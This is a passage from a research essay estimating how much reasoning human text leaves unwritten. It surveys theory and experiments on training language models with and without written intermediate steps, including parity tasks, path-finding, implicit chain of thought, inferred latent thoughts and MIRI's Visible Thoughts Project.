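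Developers also add model-written text on purpose, in very different amounts. About 65% of the training tokens listed in *KORMo* come from five large sets of web text and code that the table marks as neither synthetic nor containing reasoning traces. The Korean set of model-written reasoning in *KORMo* has 7 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the total. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model for mathematics, describes a mix in which about 40% of the filtered web text is rewrites by models. The mix also includes a substantial amount of written-out reasoning.

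When a standard network writes a text directly, it produces each token with one forward pass over the text so far. A copy of the network could predict that text with no computational gap, and only the random choice of tokens would be unpredictable. A person can pause for ten minutes before writing a word, so human writing is not limited to one forward pass of computation per token.

The gap returns when a developer removes part of the record. If a reasoning model writes 2,000 tokens of working and the developer keeps only the answer, that answer shows no more reasoning than one in a printed answer key. A web page rewritten by a model also leaves a gap, because the model saw the original and a later reader doesn't, but that reader is mostly missing information rather than reasoning. How much reasoning is hidden in model-written text therefore depends on what its developers kept, and shares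 estimated from human text don't apply to it.

### A rough estimate for human text

To estimate how often human text depends on hidden inferences, we need each kind of text's share of the total and the fraction of its tokens that depend on them. The table counts a token if a predictor that works out the unwritten steps would have at least 1 bit less loss on it than a fluent predictor that doesn't.

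| Kind of text | Share of all tokens | Rate within that text | Tokens per million of the whole mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with at least intermediate reasoning | 6% to 32% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 | 60 to 6,400 |
| Other prose | 90% to 60% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 90 to 600 |
| Code | 4% to 8% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 50 | 80 to 1,600 |
| Answer keys, game records and similar | 0.01% to 0.5% | 1 in 10 to 1 in 3 | 10 to 1,700 |
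| Total | 100% | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100 | 240 to 10,300 |

The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- The two extremes in *Unlocking Latent Value* bound the share of reasoned prose in the whole mix. Books and PDFs could push it higher.
- Code takes up about as much of the mix as it does in *KORMo* and Essential-Web.
- The share of answer keys and game records is a guess, and so are all the rates. The pump page, at 3 in 1,000, would be near the middle of the range for reasoned prose.
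- The network can see whatever the inference depends on.

The total depends most on the rate in reasoned prose. If only that rate rises, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the low total goes from 240 per million to about 1,400. If the share of reasoned prose rises from 6% to 32% instead, the low total goes only to about 470. Most of the published effort has gone into corpus labels, which help estimate the share, even though the share affects the total less.

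A developer's choice of training mix could matter about as much. Hojel and colleagues trained one of their test models on a mix that was half code. If 1 in 50 code tokens were of this kind, the code alone would contribute 10,000 such tokens per million in the mix, about as many as the whole high estimate.

Most of these inferences are not planning. For example, working out when a tank will be full takes three steps of arithmetic, without comparing possible actions. Suppose that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 5 of the inferences depend on comparing options by their results, which is another guess. Planning inferences would then make up between about 2 and 2,000 tokens per million, or between 24 million and 20 billion in a training run of 10 trillion tokens.

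The earlier calculation put the length of a computation with a million weights at 16 million bits. If each use saves 1 bit, the computation must be used 16 million times to save as many bits as its length. The low estimate of 24 million uses is enough only if one computation serves every case. If planning in human text comes in ten equally common kinds that share no machinery, each kind gets 2.4 million uses, which is too few. At the high estimate, each kind gets 2 billion, which is more than enough. Rarity alone therefore doesn't rule out a learned planner, but the range is too wide to show that training would produce one.

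A fairly small study could narrow the range between the low and high estimates. Researchers could draw 10,000 random tokens from a real training mix, write in the missing step wherever there is one, and measure how far the loss falls. They would find about 2 tokens with a missing step if the low estimate is right and about 100 if the high one is.

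## Learning from conclusions alone and learning from written steps

A network is trained only on what the author wrote. If a text gives an answer without the working, training can make that answer more probable, but it can't correct any particular step leading to it. Researchers have studied how much this matters by proving theorems about simplified learners and by training similar networks with and without the working.

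### One rule applied many times

In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) set up a simple model of the problem. An unknown rule maps a text to its next token. Starting from a prompt, the rule generates *T* tokens one at a time, and each is added to the text before the next is generated. The last of these tokens is the answer and the earlier ones are the reasoning. The rule stays the same at every step, just as a language model uses the same weights for every token.

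The learner gets examples produced by the rule and has to predict the answers to new prompts. In one version of the task, each example shows the whole chain, and in the other, only the prompt and the answer. For the ball under the cups, the first learner would see where the ball was after every swap, and the second would see only where it ended up.

If the learner knows that the rule is one of *N* candidates, it needs at most

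(2/ε) × (ln *N* + ln(1/δ))

examples to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new prompts, with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound is the same whether or not the steps are visible, and it doesn't depend on *T*. It applies to real networks too, because a network has a finite number of possible settings. With 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, ln *N* is about 89 billion, however long the hidden chain is. That is a ceiling for a learner that could check every setting, and most learning takes far fewer examples.

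Many natural sets of rules are infinite, and for these the length of the chain can matter. The usual measure of such a set is its VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs on which its rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Suppose every token is 0 or 1 and the learner sees *m* examples. If the chains are visible, there are *mT* places where the rule produced a token, and rules of VC dimension *d* can produce at most about (e*mT*/*d*)^*d* different patterns of tokens there. The logarithm of this number grows with *d* log *T*, and so does the number of examples needed. If the steps are hidden, each prompt could have continued in up to 2^*T* ways, so the same count has to cover *m* × 2^*T* places, and its logarithm grows with *dT*.

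For a chain of 1,000 steps, log₂ *T* is about 10, so the second bound is about 100 times the first. The gap isn't just a weakness of the proof, because Joshi and colleagues construct sets of rules for which any learner with fewer than *dT*/2 answers will probably still get at least a quarter of new prompts wrong.

Several papers improved these results in 2026. In April, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, 2026) removed the dependence on *T* when the steps are visible, although their bound contains another factor that can be exponential in *d*. They also show that when the steps are hidden, the number of examples needed can grow with *T* at almost any rate between constant and linear. For example, there is a set of rules whose difficulty grows as √*T*, to within a factor of two. They prove that no measure like the VC dimension can identify, with a useful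 bound, the sets for which growth is slower than linear.

In July, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removed the extra factor. It showed that learning to reproduce a whole chain without a wrong token takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning to predict a single token. Its method is impractical because it builds an enormous graph for each new prompt. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) later gave a simple method for tokens that are 0 or 1. It trains several predictors on random resamples of the examples and takes their majority vote on each token. This works because different predictors make mistakes at different steps, and at each step most of them are usually right. For chains of 1,000 steps and a 1% risk of failure, 18 predictors are enough.

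The table leaves out constants and the dependence on ε and δ.

| What the learner knows about the rule | Examples needed with steps shown | Examples needed with only answers |
|---|---|---|
| It is one of *N* rules | log *N* | log *N* |
| It comes from a set of VC dimension *d* (2025 bounds) | *d* log *T* | *dT* |
| It comes from a set of VC dimension *d* (2026 results) | *d* | Between constant and *dT*, depending on the set |

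In both versions of the task, the learner may run its rule *T* times before it answers a new prompt. A network that predicts an answer in human text without written steps has only one forward pass, so the theory describes an easier task than pretraining. The theory also assumes that one fixed rule produced every chain, while human text comes from millions of people who reason in different ways.

### When the examples are enough but the search is too hard

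A learner can have enough examples to determine a rule and still be unable to find it in a reasonable time. Joshi and colleagues show this with a very simple kind of rule, a weighted vote. Each of the last *d* bits has a weight, and the next bit is 1 if the weighted total reaches a threshold. For a chain of any length, about *d*² examples are enough to determine the weights, even if the steps are hidden.

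If the steps are visible, each written bit gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy, and a computer can solve thousands of these quickly by linear programming. A learner that sees only the answers can't write down the inequalities, because it doesn't know the bits in between. Joshi and colleagues prove that no efficient method can then do reliably better than guessing, under a standard assumption about how hard it is to learn shallow circuits. The assumption is unproved, but it would follow from the security of RSA encryption, among other things.

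They also construct a richer kind of rule that can imitate any computer program. If the steps are visible, a learner can find such a rule efficiently, and the number of examples it needs depends mainly on the program's length. Written steps therefore help a great deal when a program is short but runs for a long time.

### A secret 10 of 20 bits

Parity shows the same difference on a small scale. Suppose each line of a text contains 20 random bits followed by one final bit. Ten of the 20 positions are secretly chosen and stay the same on every line. The final bit is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise.

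Identifying the right set takes about 17.5 bits, because there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 positions from 20. Each answer gives at most one bit, so the learner needs at least 18 lines. 28 lines are almost always enough, because a wrong set gives the right answer on only half of all lines, and the chance that any wrong set still fits by then is less than one in a thousand. An ordinary computer could test all 184,756 sets almost instantly. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out a faster method, which is to treat each line as an equation and solve the equations by elimination. This takes a number of lines roughly proportional to the number of input bits.

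Training a network is much harder because, as with the hash, partial knowledge doesn't improve predictions. Someone who has found nine of the ten positions still gets only half of the answers right, because the missing bit changes the result half the time. The loss stays at 1 bit per answer until the network uses all ten positions.

Kim and Suzuki use a theorem that quantifies this. The gradient is the direction in which training changes the weights. If *F* is a bound on how strongly the network's output responds to its weights and *N* is the number of possible secret sets, then the part of the gradient that depends on the secret has a typical size of at most *F*/√*N*. For 10 bits out of 20, that bound is *F*/430, which makes the secret hard to learn this way. For 32 bits out of 64, the bound is less than *F* divided by a billion, so ordinary noise easily hides that part of the gradient and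 the secret is practically impossible to learn.

Now suppose the text also shows the working. After the 20 bits, it gives the first secret bit, the parity of the first two secret bits, the parity of the first three, and so on up to all ten. With only five bits, 1 0 1 1 0, and secret positions 1, 3 and 4, the text would continue 1, 0, 1. Each new parity depends only on the previous one and one bit of the line, so the learner has at most 20 positions to consider at each step, or 200 in total. It can also learn the steps one at a time, because a network that has learned the third step can predict that token perfectly without having learned the seventh.

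In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can compute such parities directly, so the limits on what a fixed number of layers can compute are not the obstacle here. They then trained standard transformers on written steps and on answers alone. With 6 secret bits out of 20, training on written steps reached perfect accuracy in 5 passes through the data. Training on answers alone also worked for most of the networks, but they had up to 1,000 passes over the same 10,000 lines. With 100 bits and a single layer, answer-only training did not succeed within its budget of 10 million lines once there were four secret bits, while training on written steps succeeded even when all 100 bits were secret.

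In their experiments, a network that learned the 6-bit secret from 50,000 lines of answers surprisingly failed when it had a million. Repetition seems to have helped it more than variety. Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, which is closer to the failed run.

Kim and Suzuki tested parity with 32 secret bits out of 64 and 100,000 lines. One of their networks produced 31 values in sequence, ending with its answer, but training scored only the answer. The network learned nothing, and its error was flat almost from the start. A network of the same design solved the problem when training scored every value and supplied the correct earlier ones. Room for intermediate steps didn't help the first network because training didn't show it what to put there. More recent theory supports this result. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026)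 derives a much more favourable learning bound for parity with written steps than without them.

The theorem about gradients covers only learners that receive an averaged and slightly noisy signal, and Kim and Suzuki note that other researchers have shown that networks trained in small random batches can in principle learn parity efficiently. Parity is also an extreme case. Partial understanding probably helps predict most human conclusions. Someone who knows nine of the council's ten reasons for closing a bridge can predict the decision quite well, and a chess player who looks one move ahead beats one who doesn't look ahead at all. Parity still shows that training can fail to find the hidden steps even with a large computational gap, plenty of examples and enough layers.

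### Copying an expert's moves or the expert's planning

Some older experiments in imitation learning, in which an agent learns to act by copying an expert, compared the two kinds of training on planning tasks. When the expert is a computer program, researchers can record its intermediate computations as well as its actions, but they usually keep only the actions.

In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022), Yang and colleagues trained agents to predict an expert's computations step by step, and then the expert's action. In navigation, robot manipulation and games, these agents performed much better in new layouts than agents that learned only from actions, including ones trained with improved versions of that method. They also needed more computation for each action because they had to generate the steps first.

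Hu and Clune's *Thought Cloning* (2023) is closer to the question of hidden steps. In BabyAI, a simulated world where agents follow written instructions, some agents learned from actions together with the thoughts behind them, and others learned from the actions alone. The second group could also think, in internal vectors, but had no examples of thoughts to learn from. They did worse, including on unfamiliar tasks. The thoughts were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how much real human thoughts would help. It does suggest that even agents with room for hidden thinking learn better when they see the thoughts behind the actions than when they see only the actions.

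In *Beyond A\** (2024), Lehnert and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate A\*, a standard algorithm that finds the best route to a goal by exploring the most promising options first. They logged everything the algorithm did on a set of planning problems, including the dead ends, and trained the model to predict the log followed by the solution. They then trained it further to write shorter logs that still ended in the best plan. The final model, Searchformer, still wrote out its search, but it needed fewer search steps than the A\* program it had learned from.

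### Finished routes that don't teach looking ahead

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, tested whether a network trained only on finished routes learns to look ahead. In their task, several separate paths lead out from a starting point. The network gets a shuffled list of the connections, along with the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. This is easy to do by working backwards from the goal.

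Yin, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Semformer*, repeated the experiment with two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using 200,000 training problems. These are the results for the larger model, which has 36 layers:

| Paths from the centre | Points on each path | Accuracy of guessing the path | Standard training | Predicting the whole path at once | Predicting a summary first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
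| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 1.7% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 20 | 20% | 20.1% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 20 | 10% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 4.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

With standard training, the network chose a path at random and then followed it correctly. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute this to a shortcut they name after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. In training, the network is always given the correct path so far, so to predict the fifth point, it only has to look up what is connected to the fourth. Once it has learned to do this, which happens early, predicting the later points no longer teaches it to find the path as a whole. Only the first point still requires looking ahead, and that single point provides too little training signal for the network to learn how.

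The last two columns support this explanation. In the first, the researchers hid the correct path from the network during training, so it couldn't use the shortcut. This sometimes worked extremely well and sometimes failed completely. In the second, the network had to predict a compressed summary of the whole answer before writing it, which worked every time. The smaller GPT-2, with 12 layers, also reached at least 98% this way. Both networks therefore had enough layers to look ahead, but standard training didn't teach them to do it. Adding blank tokens for more computation, without anything to predict there, made no difference.

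Even the successful networks learned only a narrow method. One trained on problems with 20 paths got 60.2% right with 21 paths and 2.8% right with 25. A general method for tracing a path back from its goal would have worked in all these cases.

According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the same limitation affects a wider range of planning tasks. That may be true of some, but the points in this task have random names, so the network has no clues to the first step unless it looks ahead. A real guidebook favours main roads and well-known towns, and a network can gradually improve its first guess by learning about them. This would lower the loss without any lookahead, though it might also give training a starting point for learning to plan. The experiment is still direct evidence against the idea that a network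 will learn to plan whenever planning would improve its predictions.

### Moving written steps into the layers

Other experiments have succeeded in training networks to do long computations without writing out the steps. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) started with a teacher network trained to write out each step of a multiplication. The teacher has an internal vector in every layer at each token it writes. The researchers took one vector from each layer, starting with the lowest layer at the first step and moving up through the layers as the working progressed. They trained a second network to produce these vectors from the problem alone, one in each of its layers, and a third to turn the vectors into the answer. They then joined the second and third networks and trained them together on answers.

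The table shows the share of five-digit by five-digit products that each model got completely right.

| Model | Layers | Trained on answers alone | Steps moved into the layers | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 2% | 96% | 100% |

There are 8.1 billion ways to multiply two five-digit numbers, and the networks trained on 808,000 examples, so they can't have memorised the answers. The smaller model got 97% right on four-digit numbers, which suggests that it had too few layers for five-digit ones. GPT-2 Medium, at least, had enough layers but didn't learn to use them when trained on answers alone.

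The method worked less well on school math word problems. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy rose from 17% to 22%, compared with 44% when it wrote out its steps. Before the final stage of training, the researchers could translate some of the network's internal states on these problems back into words that resembled the teacher's steps. After that stage, the answers were more accurate, but the network had moved away from the teacher's reasoning and the researchers could no longer translate its states this way.

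Later methods do without the teacher's internal vectors by showing the written steps at first and gradually removing them during training. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the first proof that this can work, using parity. In their experiment, the secret was a set of 16 bits out of 30, one of about 145 million possible sets. The written steps gave the parities of eight pairs of secret bits, then combined these into four parities, then two, then one.

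Researchers trained a four-layer transformer in four stages. In the first, its input included all of these steps, and its first layer learned to compute the eight pairs. They then replaced those eight steps with blanks, and the second layer learned to compute the next four from the first layer's internal results. At each stage the loss jumped and then fell again. By the end, the network received only the 30 bits and gave the right answer every time, in one pass.

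Huang and colleagues made this easier by deciding in advance which layer would handle which group of steps. Even so, the result shows that a network trained on text that showed the steps can end up with a computation it would have had almost no chance of finding from the answers alone.

This line of work now extends to more modern models. Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) observe in *LoRi* that such methods often do worse than written reasoning. Their version trains the student to match the overall pattern of the teacher's internal states in compressed form. It comes close to the accuracy of written steps on mathematics problems with Llama and Qwen models.

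### What ordinary text would have to provide

The networks that learned to multiply in their layers had help that ordinary text doesn't provide. All 808,000 examples used the same method and format. The researchers also wrote the numbers backwards, last digit first, so that the carries ran in the same direction as the text. Training also used the teacher's internal vectors, and books and web pages contain nothing like these.

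By the low estimate for human text, and assuming ten equally common kinds of planning, a network would see each kind 2.4 million times in a long training run. That is about three times the number of multiplications, so the number of examples isn't the problem. Learning from them is harder because they would be scattered among trillions of other tokens, in different words and with different amounts of the reasoning missing. A network trained only on multiplication has a much simpler task.

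The web contains versions of the same reasoning with more and fewer steps, though nobody arranges them so that the steps gradually disappear. A schoolbook works through a multiplication line by line, a later chapter gives only the partial products, and an invoice gives only the total. A network could learn the steps from the schoolbook and come to do them internally because the invoice leaves them out. This seems plausible, but none of these experiments tests it, since each uses a single task and a carefully prepared set of texts.

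Easy examples can also help a model learn hard ones. Deng and colleagues mention another group that trained a model with 2 billion weights on 50 million examples, starting with easier ones, and reached 89.9% accuracy on five-digit multiplication. Human text includes many easy sums as well as hard ones, but it doesn't present the easy ones first.

If this is how networks learn hidden steps, the easiest to learn should be those that some authors skip and others write out. Much everyday arithmetic is like this, and so is some planning, since chess books explain moves that game records only list. When nobody writes the reasoning down, a network has to discover it from the results, which it can do only if each small improvement in its reasoning also improves its predictions. The false starts behind a published proof are hard to learn either way. They rarely appear in any text unless someone adds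 them later.

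## Writing the missing thoughts into training text

In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, offered to pay authors to write interactive fiction and include the thinking behind it. Its Visible Thoughts Project was meant to collect text adventures that included the thoughts of the "dungeon master", who describes what happens after each action the player types. MIRI planned to train a language model on these stories to see whether a model that wrote out such thoughts would be easier to understand.

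In MIRI's sample, a student at a magical academy hears a shout. The story then gives only a friend's guess that it sounded like Morven, a first-year fire mage. The thoughts written before that line explain that Morven has just found a zombie, that the friend doesn't know this, and that the shout is there to introduce the plot. A reader couldn't work this out from the story so far, so the thoughts record hidden deliberation and not just skipped steps. The format also had an optional note for when the dungeon master saw no way forward and had to back up, a kind of false start that finished stories leave out.

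The thoughts were supposed to average about 250 words per step, five times as long as the piece of story they led to. A full run of 1,000 steps would have about 300,000 words and take a skilled author around two months. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and $1 million for a batch of 100 more. By January 2022 it had one acceptable partial run of 266 steps. In March 2023 it cut the pay for new runs to $10 a step, about half the original rate, and in May 2024 it closed the project. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that it had hoped to get a useful data set and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but that neither happened and the field had moved on.

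Even the full 100 runs would have contained only about 30 million words, while language models train on trillions. Later projects have used models to write the thoughts instead.

### Whether the thoughts produce the story

One participant in the online discussion of MIRI's announcement objected that a model could predict the thoughts and the story by unrelated mechanisms, in which case the thoughts would reveal nothing about how the model wrote the story. Another replied that this might depend on the order. If the thought comes after the story text, the model is making up a rationale for something it has already written, whereas a model that writes the thought first has it in context when writing the story.

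The reply is right about the order, but a thought in a model's input can still have no effect on what it writes. MIRI's plan included a better check, editing the thoughts to see whether the story changed to match. Suppose someone edits the thoughts so that a teacher is shouting. If the friend still says it sounds like Morven, the model isn't using that thought. If the friend now recognises the teacher, the thought does affect the story, although the layers may also be doing planning that isn't in the written thoughts.

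The human authors' thoughts could have the same problem, since people often give wrong explanations for their own choices. Another commenter suggested having one person write the thoughts and a second person write the next step, working only from what was on the page.

### Inferring the thoughts from finished text

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, had a model guess the thinking behind existing web pages. They call each guess a latent thought. Their method treats a piece of text *X* as if the author first had a thought *Z* and then wrote *X* because of it:

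p(*Z*, *X*) = p(*Z*) × p(*X* | *Z*)

Both probabilities also depend on the text before *X*. On the page about the garden pump, *X* could be the sentence ending in "quarter past ten", and *Z* could be "3,000 ÷ 40 is 75 minutes, which is an hour and a quarter". The total loss in bits is the loss on the thought plus the loss on the sentence given the thought. The network therefore has to predict the thought too, but it can do so one small step at a time.

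Web pages don't include *Z*, so it has to be inferred from *X*. Ruan and colleagues cut each page into chunks of about eight sentences. For each chunk, they had GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, read the chunk and up to three earlier ones, then write the missing background knowledge and reasoning. It wrote about 2.3 tokens for every token of original text.

They then trained a much smaller model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, on the chunks and thoughts together. A random coin flip decided the order each time:

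- With *Z* before *X*, the network learns to think of "75 minutes" from the earlier text and then to use it to predict "quarter past ten".
- With *Z* after *X*, the network sees "quarter past ten" and learns to infer the calculation behind it.

A marker tells the network which order to expect. Otherwise this is ordinary next-token prediction, and one network learns both tasks.

GPT-4o-mini writes each thought after seeing the text it is supposed to lead to, so the thought can reveal things no reader could have worked out, such as how much the builder allowed for broken tiles. The drop in loss on *X* is therefore not a clean measure of the computational gap.

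The main experiment used 480 million tokens of mathematical web text and a training budget of 8 billion tokens, so most of the models saw the same material several times. Ruan and colleagues tested them on GSM8K and on MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, and let them write out their reasoning before answering.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated about 16 times | 5.7% | 5.8% |
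| 8 billion tokens of original text, without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with step-by-step reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original text with latent thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote the thoughts, so some of the gain may come from copying its knowledge and style. But it also wrote the plain paraphrases, which did no better than fresh original text. Adding reasoning to the paraphrases raised the MATH score by eight points. This is good evidence that mathematical web pages leave out reasoning that a small model can learn from.

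Placing each thought next to the passage it explains also helped. When the researchers mixed the same thoughts with unrelated passages, the scores fell to 22.4% on MATH and 20.2% on GSM8K.

The experiment doesn't show that the original writers had the generated thoughts. Ruan and colleagues describe these thoughts as consistent and clean, but real thinking is often inconsistent and messy. For a proof that introduces a surprising polynomial, GPT-4o-mini would probably write a tidy justification and leave out the month of failed attempts that led to the polynomial.

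### A model that improves its own thoughts

Ruan and colleagues also tried to do without the stronger model. They first trained TinyLlama on 240 million tokens of text with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini, and then had it write thoughts for a larger collection itself. For each chunk it wrote four candidates and gave each one a weight:

weight = p(*Z*) × p(*X* | *Z*) ÷ q(*Z* | *X*)

Here q(*Z* | *X*) is the probability that the network writes this thought after seeing the text. Suppose the network has two candidates for the pump sentence. The probabilities are invented and are far higher than real ones would be for whole sentences.

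| Thought | p(*Z*) | p(*X* given *Z*) | q(*Z* given *X*) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That takes 75 minutes" | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "We will finish at quarter past ten" | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.003 |

The second thought predicts the sentence better, but only because it reveals the answer. It gets a low weight because it is hard to come up with before reading the sentence but obvious afterwards. The method picks one candidate at random in proportion to the weights, so here it picks the calculation about 97% of the time.

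The researchers then trained a new copy of TinyLlama on the text with the chosen thoughts, used that copy to write better thoughts, and repeated the process. The logarithm of the average weight is, on average, no higher than the logarithm of p(*X*), and it gets closer to that value as the number of candidates grows. More candidates should therefore give better thoughts, and in the experiment the MATH scores rose as the number of candidates increased from one to eight.

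MATH scores improved for three rounds, or four if the researchers fine-tuned the models on MATH's training problems. The models also beat others given the same amount of training on the original text alone. A model can therefore get better at inferring thoughts without a stronger model's help at each round, although GPT-4o-mini provided the starting examples. However, GSM8K scores fell over the rounds unless the models were fine-tuned, and more training on mathematical text tended to make the models worse at predicting general web text.

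### Which tokens benefit from a thought

An earlier method didn't need a stronger model even to start. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) had Mistral 7B, a pretrained open model, write a short thought after every token of ordinary web text. The model predicted the text both with and without the thought, and a small added network set how much weight each prediction got. Training made a thought more likely if it helped the model predict the next few real tokens better than the other thoughts tried at the same place did on average.

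Thinking helped very little on the average token, and the gains were concentrated on tokens that were hard to predict. In an example that Zelikman and colleagues examined, it helped with the name of a theorem that applied and the first words of the next step in a proof. On a chemistry page, the model began to write out the reaction that forms magnesium nitride in its thought, which helped it predict that the procedure starts with heating the metal. There is little to think about when predicting the "ing" after "the person is run". Zelikman and colleagues suspect that extra thought makes little or no difference to predicting most online text.

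This fits the estimate that few tokens in human text depend on a hidden inference. But the theorem names and the magnesium example mostly involve recalling a relevant fact, which takes only a step or two, and neither requires comparing possible actions. A gain on hard tokens is therefore weak evidence that the missing thoughts were plans.

The model also got better at answering questions. After training on mathematical web pages, its score on GSM8K rose from 5.9% to 10.9%, and its score on a test of common sense rose from 36.3% to 47.2%. Training on general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%, probably because reasoning helps to predict fewer of the tokens in that text.

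In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions and trained only on the hard tokens, where a small model's predictions were uncertain. Their 14-billion-weight model, which could already reason at length, wrote a chain of thought and then guessed what came next. It got a reward of 1 if the guess matched the real text and 0 otherwise.

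Before this training, the model guessed 20.4% of the hardest tokens correctly when it didn't think first and 1.4% when it did. It was good at solving problems, but evidently hadn't learned to use thinking to predict someone else's solution. After training, it guessed 23.8% correctly with thinking. Even in mathematics, much of the remaining error probably comes from the writer's choice of method and wording, which the model can't work out from the preceding text.

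### Rewarding thoughts by the bits they save

A reward of 1 or 0 gives no credit to a thought that makes the right token more likely but not the top guess. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a finer reward:

reward = log₂ p(next token | text so far, thought) − log₂ p(next token | text so far)

If a thought raises the probability of the real next token from 1/8 to 1/2, for example, the reward is 2 bits. (The paper uses a different base for the logarithm.) The starting probability, 1/8 here, comes from a slowly updated copy of the network that predicts without a thought. The method needs no answer key, so it works on any text.

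This is close to the earlier proposal to count hidden inferences by inserting the missing step and measuring how far the loss falls. It also avoids the problem with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, because the network generates its thought before it receives the next token, so the thought can't reveal that token. Any fall in loss has to come from computation or from knowledge already stored in the network. Average rewards for different kinds of text would therefore be a useful estimate of how much each kind leaves for a given network to work out.

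Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, choosing one token at random from each document. The model's average score on a set of mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. After both versions received identical further training, the one trained with the method still scored higher, at 42.5% compared with 39.9%.

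Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) combined inserted thoughts with rewards in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. They had a large open model add thoughts to web and mathematical text, then trained Llama-3-8B on the result. In a second stage, Llama wrote its own thoughts and a continuation, and the large model judged whether the continuation matched the original text. The table gives averages over five reasoning tests, before and after a final round of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

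| Training added to Llama-3-8B | Before the final round | After it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Original text | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Text with inserted thoughts | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| Inserted thoughts, then rewards | 33.9% | 38.4% |

The results were different for Qwen3-8B, which was already much better at mathematics. Training on inserted thoughts cut its GSM8K score from 90.7% to 63.9%, while training on the original text cut it only to 82.2%. The reward stage brought the score back to 89.1%. Training on another model's thoughts can evidently damage a model that already reasons well, so the large gains for Llama may partly reflect how little written reasoning it had learned.

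### How much model-written reasoning goes into pretraining

Developers now add such reasoning to the training data of models that people use. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from models' chains of thought during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano had pretraining data that included the kind of examples developers once saved for fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues don't say how large a share these made up, and there seems to be no general figure for recent corpora. The reasoning set in *KORMo*, at 0.2% of the tokens, is one of the few with a known size.

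In Ruan and colleagues' experiments, thoughts made up about 70% of the text that included latent thoughts, so the results may not carry over to a corpus where thoughts make up only a fraction of a percent.

Huang and colleagues trained a small model on 10 billion tokens, varying the shares of mathematical web text and problems with written-out solutions. They then measured its loss (given here in bits per token) on the solutions in GSM8K.

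| Share of written-out solutions in training | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 |
| 10% | 2.33 |
| 20% | 2.32 |
| 50% | 2.55 |
| 100% | 10.84 |

A little written reasoning helped a lot, but too much did harm. But the collection of solutions had only 277 million tokens, so the model trained only on them saw each one about 36 times and overfitted. The best share would probably be higher with a larger collection. In another experiment that kept the total amount of reasoning fixed, the model did best when the solutions were in the mix from the beginning. The test solutions also show their steps, so a lower loss on them means the model predicts written reasoning better. It doesn't show that the model has learned to fill in steps that a text leaves out.

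Some developers have models write whole textbooks and exercises for training. Ruan and colleagues count Microsoft's Phi-4 among the small models trained this way. Such text leaves little hidden work for a similar model. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar reason for adding thoughts to human text. Its example is the token "890", the answer to a problem that requires polynomial division and some facts about divisors. A model that can't do all of this in one pass may only memorise the number, which won't help with the next problem.

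### Less work for the layers or better inference of hidden thoughts

These results can be read in two ways, with different consequences for the argument about inner planners. Written thoughts might leave the layers with less to compute. If "75 minutes" is on the page, the network no longer has to do the division in the same pass that predicts "quarter past ten", so training does less to make it learn the whole calculation internally. Alternatively, written thoughts might teach the network what people usually leave out, so that it gets better at working out those steps when they are missing. Adding thoughts to the training text would then increase hidden reasoning.

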